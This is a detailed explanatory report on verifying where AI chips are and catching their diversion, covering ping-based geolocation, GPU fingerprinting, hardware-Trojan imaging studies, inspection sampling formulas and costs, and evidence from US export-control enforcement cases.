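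| Many distributed probes timing a B200's host machine | 169 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| Many distributed probes timing a V100's host machine | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |

The probes placed the B200 within 44 km of its declared site and the V100 within 270 km. Most of the difference came from the distance to the nearest landmark. The calculation discarded a physically impossible time from one of the B200's 169 probes, whose owner had probably registered it in the wrong place. Landmarks therefore need verified locations too.

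For the B200, the probes timed replies from an open network port on the host machine, not from the GPU itself. The result locates the machine, and linking it to a particular GPU requires separate evidence. The machines' operators were also not trying to deceive anyone. The seven-step plan cites studies that located ordinary internet nodes with a precision of about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It says that accuracy still needs empirical testing in the countries where the chips are legally allowed.

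### Fingerprints in place of keys

If an owner could extract a chip's secret key, a decoy at the approved site could answer the pings while the real chip worked elsewhere. Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, and an engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says it is very small and difficult to remove. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. These protections are good against a reseller with a large stock of GPUs but weaker against a state with a specialised laboratory. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

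Their alternative is to recognise a chip by small differences left by manufacturing. A program makes different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The program also takes a number, called a seed, that changes the race and therefore the fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier would later choose one of those seeds that had not yet been used, so that the owner could not reuse an earlier answer.

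Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200s, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). At the lower end of that interval, there would still be 1,500 errors among 100,000 chips. The error rate could be even higher because each fingerprint would have many more similar ones than it had among 24 chips.

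Alpay and Alpay measured a different kind of fingerprint, the time each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. This fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. They compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products, so they rely on earlier research for evidence that two chips of the same model can be told apart. Neither project followed chips over years of use, and Tee and Happel list transport, power cuts and temperature changes among the conditions still to test.

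Speed is a bigger problem when the fingerprint has to prove location. The H200 program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, so a 1% variation in running time would create 29 ms of uncertainty, which corresponds to 2,900 km. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could hide a move of similar length. The verifier could time a quick signed reply and check the fingerprint separately, but then the fingerprint would not show which chip had sent the reply. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip quickly enough. Establishing that would take repeated attempts to break the method, ideally with Nvidia's knowledge of how its GPUs work.

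Registration also takes time. Weekly checks over five years would use up 260 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, registering each chip before sale would take about 100 minutes. That looks practical for new chips, but chips already sold could be registered only if their owners brought them in.

### Silent chips and unknown users

Pings cannot reach a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect the method to reveal little during shipping and storage, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. Supporters reply that a smuggled chip is of little use until someone turns it on. The new owner must then either let it respond to pings, which may reveal the move, or stop it from responding, which is itself suspicious. IAPS lists chips that have stopped reporting as one of the signs that should prompt an investigation.

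A chip can also be silent for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a delayed construction project. Its silence is useful evidence only if a registry shows who should have the chip and when it should be running. The seven-step plan would have owners report resales and retirements. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest randomly requiring owners to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This would work for idle chips too, though staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

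A stronger response would be to make a chip slow down or stop working when it fails a check, so that its owner could no longer gain by preventing it from responding. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a network fault could disable an honest company's data centre. The seven-step plan would allow this response only after thorough testing of the location system.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that even a correct location can mislead. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is right, and the seven-step plan says it cannot deal with adversaries who rent chips in permitted countries or make their own. A location check can still reveal that a chip has left its declared country, which checks on the original buyer may miss.

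Hoefer also warns that users could route pings through proxies or disable them, and that responsible companies would bear most of the burden. Proxies are a serious threat to unsigned pings, but if the ping is signed, the proxy has to fetch the signature from the real chip, which adds delay. AI Frontiers points out that slowed replies can make the chip's possible region so large that its size becomes a warning sign. The objection about burden is harder to dismiss, because honest owners would have to open their networks to the landmarks and explain false alarms, and nobody knows yet how many there would be.

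Some critics fear that location checks would become a surveillance tool. Checks based on timing do not require access to the data on a chip, and they give only a rough position. The privacy risk depends more on what else the same firmware can do and who controls its updates.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Signatures and fingerprints can identify a chip without showing that its circuits match the intended design. Someone at the factory could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit change that might leak data or bypass security. If the change affected the part that measures and signs the firmware, the attestation could be false even though the key was genuine.

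In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes by comparing microscope images with design files. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer features. Because the chips already existed, one team altered the design files instead, making ten changes for each chip. Each change either added a standard cell, a small ready-made block that carries out a logical operation, or replaced one with another. The second team then looked for mismatches without knowing where they were.

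To see the cells, this team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the design and compared them cell by cell.

| Generation | Cells examined | Planted changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
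| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. If the misses had been randomly distributed among the 40 changes, all three would have been on that chip only about once in 82 times. Detection was worse on the newest generation, but the experiment tested only one chip per generation, so it could not show whether the cause was the finer features, the images or the choice of cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* partly blames image quality. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust could cover a whole row of cells. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better software to help.

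In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with better software. They averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove dust and noise, then compared the patterns of tiny vertical connections inside the cells. They found all 40 planted changes, including those missed in 2023, and had fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one.

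In the averaged pictures of all four generations, some cells with different functions also looked the same or almost the same, a problem that better software cannot fix. The 28 nm chip had markedly more of these cells. The first experiment mostly missed these pairs because its replacements were chosen at random. Dorschel and colleagues showed that a knowledgeable attacker could use them to weaken the security of a small processor without the change showing in images of this kind. More expensive imaging might tell some of the cells apart, and electrical tests might reveal the change. The cheapest remedy is for designers to avoid look-alike cells, which according to the paper should have little effect on chip area or speed.

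Both studies assume that the design contained nothing malicious when it left the designer and that the attacker only swaps or adds standard cells. Neither tests for a dishonest designer or a factory that alters the silicon in subtler ways.

### The distance to a current AI chip

Nvidia's H100 and B200 are made with 4 nm-class processes, several generations beyond 28 nm. None of these imaging experiments covered a process that fine. The trend from 40 to 28 nm suggests that look-alike cells may be more common at 4 nm, but four chips are too few to extrapolate from. A competition described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* used a 7 nm process, but it tested computer layouts rather than finished chips. Four teams with a total of 23 designers tried to protect their layouts against three expert attackers, and even the most carefully optimised layouts still had some exploitable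 weaknesses.

Large chips would also take much longer to inspect. The examined area of the 28 nm chip was less than one square millimetre and took about 36 hours to photograph, while a large AI chip has several hundred square millimetres of silicon. At the same rate, 500 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about two years, and longer if the chip had smaller features, which require sharper images. Several microscopes could share the work, but each inspection would still destroy the chip. The results apply to other chips only if the factory made them all the same way, so a small sample might miss tampering limited to selected batches.

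An AI chip also contains more than one die, or piece of silicon. The B200 has two large processor dies and stacks of memory from other factories. A clean image of one die does not show whether the other die, the memory or the layer that connects them has been altered. Alpay and Alpay could detect the two-die structure by timing alone, because reading memory attached to the far die took about 30 clock cycles longer. That would expose a provider that had substituted an older model, but a few altered cells would probably not affect the timing. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes that one die measure the electrical properties of its neighbours and of the connecting layer. The method can look for a dormant Trojan without destroying the chip. Its tests used reprogrammable chips, and it needs a trusted reference measurement of a good package, which is hard to obtain if the buyer already distrusts the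 manufacturer.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), an Oxford survey of attacks and defences from chip design through to manufacturing, found that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It proposes combining several techniques, with higher levels of assurance for chips where a successful attack would do more harm. Neutral third parties would carry out the checks, using methods of sharing data that protect manufacturers' secrets. The US National Security Agency is moving towards a similar system of levels for custom chips. The chip company Rambus reports that the agency released guidance for the first of three planned levels in August 2026.

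The small security chips used in some verification designs should be easier to inspect than the AI chips themselves. Designers could leave look-alike cells out of these chips, and if an older factory made them, inspectors could image samples with methods close to those already tested. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also proposes oversight of the factory, including equipment that would make only the approved design unless a representative of an international body authorised a change. An attacker would have to defeat several of these safeguards at once to insert a backdoor. No factory has yet tried this arrangement on chips that rival states both have to trust.

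A verification system could also depend less on what is inside any chip, as the network gateway does. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes another such system, which operators could add to existing data centres. Guards and inspectors would check that every device is correctly wired, without deep inspection of the silicon, and the system would never rely on keys, fingerprints and tamper-evident seals alone to defend against counterfeits. Its proposers want critics to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.

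## Calculations of how inspection effort grows with chips, designs and resale

Inspectors cannot examine 20 million AI chips one by one, but they can check a random sample. A short formula gives the number of checks needed for a good chance of finding at least one violation. That number depends on the share of chips in violation, so a growing stock requires more checks only if the number of chips in violation grows more slowly than the stock.

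### The sample size

Suppose inspectors have a register of every chip, draw entries at random, and check whether each chip is at its registered location. If a fraction f of the chips is in violation, one check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a compliant chip. The probability that n checks all do so is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one violation with probability p, the inspectors need (1 − f)ⁿ to be no higher than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives the number of checks, rounded up:

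n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violating chip, inspectors need to check a random sample of roughly 3 divided by the share of chips in violation, when that share is small. If 100,000 chips are in violation among 20 million, which is about the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the share is 0.5% and the sample is 598 chips.

| Case | Share in violation | Checks needed |
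|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 20 million chips, 95% probability | 0.5% | 598 |
| Stock doubles, violation does not | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| Stock and violation both double | 0.5% | 598 |
| Violation of only 10,000 chips | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| First case, but 99% probability | 0.5% | 919 |

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued and the violation stayed at 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would need about 2,000 checks after one year and 21,500 after three. Inspectors also do not know the exact size of the stock. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. If the true stock were 30 million or 13 million instead of 20 million, inspectors would need about 900 or 400 checks, which would hardly change their budget.

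Actual smuggling is probably above 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. With 20 million chips on the register, inspectors would need 206 checks at the low estimate, or 36 at the high one, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one smuggled chip.

Finding one chip could be enough to expose a state that had promised to have no undeclared chips, but a single smuggled chip leads inspectors to only one smuggling ring. If ten separate rings held 10,000 chips each, a sample of 598 would have only a 26% chance of including a chip from any particular ring, and finding all ten with 95% probability would take about 10,500 checks.

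The draws also have to be independent. Smugglers often move whole servers, so after checking one chip in a server, an inspector learns almost nothing new from checking the others. If each server holds eight chips, inspectors could reduce travel by checking every chip in 75 servers, for a total of 600 checks. But if smugglers always moved whole servers, those 600 checks would be equivalent to 75 independent ones, and the chance of finding a violation would be 31%.

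Owners must not be able to predict the draws either. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable security mechanism. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the objection is statistically sound. An owner who knows the audit date can hide chips or borrow back those it has sold.

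Inspectors can reduce their work by focusing on chips that are more likely to be in violation. If 80,000 of the 100,000 violating chips had passed through resellers that handled only 2 million chips, checking 74 of those 2 million would be enough. Smugglers who noticed the pattern would switch to other resellers, so inspectors would still have to pick some of the chips they check from the whole stock.

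### Checks that miss violations

An inspector may check a violating chip and miss the violation. If a check detects a violation with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. The number of checks required rises from 598 to 1,197 if checks miss half of all violations, and to 5,990 if they miss nine in ten. A check that often misses violations can therefore still be useful if inspectors can repeat it enough times.

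This adjustment assumes that misses are independent, but a trick that works on one inspector may work on all of them. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) reports that smugglers allegedly used "dummy servers" to deceive American inspectors and removed labels and serial numbers with a hairdryer. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. If there is a 10% chance that smugglers have a trick that defeats every check of this kind, no number of checks can raise the probability of detection above 90%, and 598 checks give about 86%. Money for more visits would then be better spent on a second kind of check that the same trick does not defeat.

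False alarms add follow-up investigations to the work of checking chips. In the first case above, about three of the 598 random checks would be on violating chips. If the check also wrongly flagged 1% of honest owners, it would produce about six false alarms, and inspectors would have to investigate nine cases to confirm three violations.

### Shavit's calculation

Shavit applied the same reasoning to a harder task, catching a forbidden training run through the snapshots of model weights that each chip stores at random moments. The run takes H FLOP, each chip performs a FLOP a day, and the run lasts T days, so it needs at least H/(aT) chips out of a total stock of C. Inspectors sample s chips every Tₘ days. If a chip stores r snapshots a day on average, it holds at least one after Tₘ days with probability 1 − e^(−rTₘ). The number of chips to sample in each period is then:

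s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−rTₘ))) × Tₘ/T

This is the basic formula with two additions. H/(aTC) is the fraction of chips in violation, and 1 − e^(−rTₘ) is the probability that a check on one of them finds evidence. With one snapshot every ten days and inspections every 30 days, that probability is 95%. The factor Tₘ/T spreads the checks over all the inspection periods during a long run. The inequality sign is the other way round in an appendix to the paper, but the version here is correct, because dividing by a negative logarithm reverses the sign.

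Shavit calculated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. He assumed one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent them to a central site, so the scheme would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

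The 232,000 checks are nearly 400 times the 598 in the first example, even though the stock is only half as large, because the violation is so small. A developer could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in a year on about 105 of these fast chips, or one chip in 95,000. Larger runs take far fewer checks to catch. For a stock of 10 million H100s, Shavit's figure falls from 77,200 checks a year for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 6,020 for one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

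Shavit found that using fewer chips for longer barely lowers the probability of detection, because each chip then goes through more rounds of sampling. Even a run that took 100 times as long would lower it by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time would raise it.

Shavit assumed that the chips run at full speed, which favours the developer, because real training is slower and needs more chips, making it easier to detect. The paper's calculation favours the inspectors in another respect, because it covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there, and a run that barely exceeds the limit leaves very few later snapshots. To catch smaller violations, a government would have to set its detection threshold below the legal limit and pay for the additional checks.

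The number of checks is nearly proportional to the computing power of the whole stock (a × C) divided by the size of the forbidden run (H). It makes no difference whether the stock grows through more chips or faster ones. Suppose total capacity keeps growing 3.3 times a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (the low end of the estimates Barnett collected). Catching a run that produces a model of that capability would then take about ten times as many checks every year. Shavit's 232 inspectors would rise to 2,300 after one year and 23,000 after two.

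If training runs grew as fast as the stock of chips, the number of checks would stay about the same. Sampling therefore suits a rule about the largest training runs at any given time much better than a permanent ban on models above some level of capability.

### More chip designs

A verifier also needs tools that work on every type of chip. The cost of this is easiest to see in a simple model, which is an illustration and not a published estimate:

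total cost = (designs × fixed cost per design) + (checks × cost per check)

The fixed cost covers developing and testing the software that lets chips of a particular design respond to the verifier. The table below uses $1 million per design, the upper limit IAPS gave in 2024 for setting up a software scheme for location checks and maintaining it for several years. The cost per check is $250, which is an assumed $250,000 a year per inspector, including travel, divided by Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector.

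| Number of designs | Cost with 598 checks | Cost with 232,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.15 million | $59 million |
| 10 | $10.15 million | $68 million |
| 40 | $40.15 million | $98 million |

Engineering accounts for nearly all the cost when inspectors are looking for a large violation, and each new design adds almost as much as the first. When they are looking for a small one, visits make up most of the cost until there are dozens of designs. The $1 million figure is probably far too low for a scheme that needs new hardware, in which case engineering would be most of the cost in both columns.

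The number of checks needed does not rise with the number of designs as long as inspectors divide the checks in proportion to each design's share of the stock. This holds even if all the violations are in a rare design. If one design accounts for 5% of 20 million chips and includes all 100,000 violating chips, it gets only 30 of the 598 checks, but one in ten of its chips is in violation, so 30 checks find at least one with about 96% probability. A government that wanted 95% confidence about each of ten designs separately would need 5,980 checks if 0.5% of each design's chips were in violation.

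According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Out of 598 checks, Nvidia's chips would therefore get at least 359. In ChinaTalk's October 2026 podcast *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimated that the Chinese-designed chips in China amount to around a million H100-equivalents, against more than 30 million in the United States, though he called everyone's numbers hazy. On those figures, all Chinese designs together, including Huawei's, make up about 3% of the total and would get fewer than 20 checks.

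These shares are not equally reliable. Epoch AI bases its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips mainly on a company disclosure. For Google's TPUs, it divides estimated spending by an estimated price, which depends on the profit margin of Google's supplier Broadcom. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. The sampling formula still works with errors of this size in the total, but a mass balance for Google or Huawei might count thousands of chips as missing that never existed.

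Four companies also have more than four designs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which customers can use to show where their chips are, supports three generations: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, such as the H100, would therefore need a separate method even though the same company made them.

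Google and Amazon pose a different problem because they design chips and also run large data centres. Nvidia can help a verifier check the owners of chips it has sold, but when Google runs its own TPUs, the company that certifies the chips is also the one under inspection. The verifier may then need its own measurements or physical access, which would raise engineering and inspection costs.

If the verifier cannot check one of the chip designs, sampling the others more heavily does not help against a deliberate violator, who would use the design that nobody can check. A careless violator might still be caught. Huawei's chips matter little to a scheme that only enforces US export rules, because smugglers bring American designs into China, but they would be the most important chips to include in a treaty between the United States and China. If the treaty left them out, inspectors could examine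 every Nvidia, Google and Amazon chip in the world and still miss a large training run. At full speed, a million H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three hours, and 1% of them would need about 12 days.

Physical inspection is less sensitive to the number of designs than remote checking is. A visitor can count chips and read serial numbers in much the same way whatever the design, so there is little up-front work and nearly all the effort goes into the visits. Remote checks require engineering for each design, but each additional ping takes almost no effort.

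### Losses at resale

Inspectors can sample only chips that are on the register. In the past, companies sometimes tracked chips by having employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and prone to abuse, and says that accounting for millions of individual chips at every stage is hard.

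Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes a route with four handovers, from the chip's designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor, a reseller and finally the end user. If, for illustration, 2% of the remaining records were lost at each handover, about 8% of the chips (1 − 0.98⁴) would be missing from the register after four handovers, and about 18% after ten.

For a stock of 20 million chips, a 7.8% loss is about 1.55 million. Poor record-keeping alone would then produce a gap close to the top of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling through 2025, and a mass balance with that much error could not show whether any smuggling had taken place. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the largest cloud companies probably buy through shorter chains. If the four handovers applied only to the 29% of compute that the five largest owners do not hold, and the rest lost nothing, about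 450,000 chips would be missing from the records, which is still more than the low end of the smuggling range.

The effect of these losses on sampling depends on which chips drop out of the register. If compliant and diverted chips are equally likely to drop out, the share of violations among the remaining chips stays the same, and 598 checks are still enough. But smugglers have a strong incentive to lose the records of diverted chips. If all 100,000 diverted chips are among the 1.55 million missing ones, the register contains no violations, and no number of random checks of it will find any.

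It would then make more sense to investigate the missing chips. About one in 16 of them would be diverted, so tracing 45 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted chip. Each trace would take much longer than a visit to a data centre, because investigators would have to start with the last recorded owner and follow invoices through companies that may have closed or be in countries that refuse to help. Still, 45 traces would be manageable, and each would also show at which handover the chip went missing.

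Better records would reduce the number of missing chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require companies to notify it of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips (CNAS 2025). If this halved the loss at each handover to 1%, about 4% of chips would go missing over four handovers instead of 8%. Reducing the number of handovers from four to two would have almost the same effect. A smuggler would not report the sale, but BIS's records would still show the last company that had complied, which investigators could question first.

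### Pings and physical inspections compared

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have compared the cost of different location checks by simulation. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the results in *Tracking AI Chips* and a companion article on costs. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, they first reviewed five kinds of method:

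- physical inspections;
- inspections of chips that owners send in by mail;
- inspections by video;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which can use GPS, the network around the chip, or timed pings.

They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. Avellar and Grunewald similarly considered video less demanding than a visit but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage.

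The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The cost model above shows why the result is so consistent. If 0.5% of chips are diverted and a visit costs $250, inspectors need an average of 200 visits, costing $50,000, to find one diverted chip. A ping scheme that covers ten designs at $1 million each would cost $10 million. It would match the inspectors' cost per diverted chip found if it detected 200 of the 100,000 diverted chips, or 0.2%. Pings can therefore miss nearly all diverted chips and still cost less per chip found, because they reach every chip with the right software, while each visit reaches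 only one.

Follow-up visits narrow the advantage of pings over random inspections. If pings wrongly flagged 1% of 20 million chips, inspectors would have to make about 200,000 visits at a cost of $50 million. The ping scheme would then have to find about 1,200 diverted chips to match random inspections, which is still only 1.2% of all diverted chips.

If smugglers learned to defeat pings altogether, pings would find nothing at any price, and inspections would do better as long as they found a single chip. Inspections never did better in the CSET simulation, so none of its scenarios can have combined useless pings with working inspections. The simulation's result therefore depends on the assumption that at least some smugglers fail to fool the pings, which is less safe to assume of a state than of a reseller.

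Pings also need software on the chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will also carry out physical inspections after delivery. That is about 0.5% of a stock of 20 million chips. If diverted chips were as likely as any others to have the software, pings could find at most about 500 of the 100,000 diverted chips. That would still exceed the 200 needed in the example without false alarms, but a smuggler would prefer GPUs without the tool. TecnoAndroid rightly notes that the number of GPUs covered does not measure how well the tool works against diversion.

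The CSET simulation counted the chips that each method would detect. Location checks might also discourage smuggling because smugglers would have to spend money to get around them, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how large this effect would be. He also said that pings have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar approach, using pings for initial detection and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

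The cost of such a scheme is still disputed. IAPS's upper limit of $1 million works out at about five cents per chip for 20 million chips. Transformer reports that industry bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, later told a congressional committee that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome" and could "come at too great a cost". They wanted a review of technical feasibility first.

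These claims may not conflict, because companies must also account for the work of complying, and Nvidia fears losing foreign customers who distrust tracked chips. The IAPS figure also allows for few follow-up inspections. At $250 a visit, $1 million pays for 4,000 inspections. If pings wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate 20,000 false alarms, which would cost $5 million.

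## What export enforcement has shown about tracking chips and their users

Export control is the largest real-world test of tracking AI chips. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have had a strong financial reason to evade them. Investigators have mostly followed leads rather than checking random samples from a register, so their cases are evidence of which methods can catch smugglers, but not of how many escaped.

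### How investigators found diverted chips

Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry, companies' voluntary disclosures and checks on buyers overseas. By his count, indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. He thinks stopping all smuggling is impossible and the aim should be to break up the large rings.

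Some of the evidence of chip smuggling comes from the smugglers' own encrypted messages (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in selected shipments, according to two people interviewed by Reuters and quoted in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025). These trackers don't rely on any feature of the chip, but officials have to suspect a shipment before they can track it.

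Journalists have found smugglers by contacting people who sell restricted American chips. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers there can advertise. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited interviews by The Information with members of eight H100 smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

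Trade records can reveal diversion without the smugglers' cooperation. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

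Analysts can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, because a smuggler has more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. But customs offices also classify and value goods differently for innocent reasons, and these totals do not identify the chips inside the servers.

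On-site checks have a mixed record. A $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still lists the chips among the alleged diversions. The Information found that smugglers who received notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers. Attestation would expose such a copy if the chip supports it and can be switched on.

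### Allegations and proof

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power, and neither is proven.

In the larger case, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent them on to China. The indictment gives a specific figure only for $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the other servers went there, because the front company could not store or use so many. If that is true, a basic check of the buyer's premises could have raised suspicion without any technology in the chips. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public, so other undisclosed investigations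 may be under way.

The second case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It shows how hard a mass balance can be even for a single customer. Import records show that Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, more than a third, unaccounted for. Some of these could have been in storage, in transit or at a site the count did not cover. Epoch AI therefore allows that none may have been diverted.

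Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. But a count of deployed GPUs cannot show what happened to any that Megaspeed never deployed. Settling the matter would require matching the serial numbers of the imported chips with those found at the sites and tracing the rest. The count also needs regular updates, because GPUs at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre may have moved or changed hands since the landlord ended Megaspeed's 68.4-megawatt contract there in April 2026.

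The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, that of a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI cites a plea deal for its claim that 1,776 H100s in that case reached China. Those chips account for about 0.6% of the computing power on its list.

Nvidia's account of the problem has changed. In a June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes Huang's earlier claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October, according to Infobae, the company was calling the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant compared with China's existing capacity. In December Huang acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China, according to a headline in the Vietnamese outlet CafeF. "Insignificant" fits the proven cases, but not the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations. If those allegations are largely true, the known cases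 alone come to about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself.

### From known cases to a total

CSET's figure of over 450,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.086 million. Many of the chips were newer models, so the 466,000 are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. Epoch AI combined an estimate based on chips leaving legal supply chains with one based on sales inside China, giving more weight to the first.

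The first estimate starts from the alleged cases. Epoch AI reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of diversion that investigators detect. A simplified version of the calculation, with rounded inputs, shows which assumption matters most. Suppose three-quarters of the chips in the Supermicro case and half of those missing from Megaspeed reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. That would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are 80% accurate, about 153,000 remain:

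- If investigators detect 80% of diversion, the total is about 190,000.
- If they detect 25%, the total is about 610,000.
- If they detect 10%, the total is about 1.5 million.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this estimate, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median rate of 25%, partly because studies put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals.

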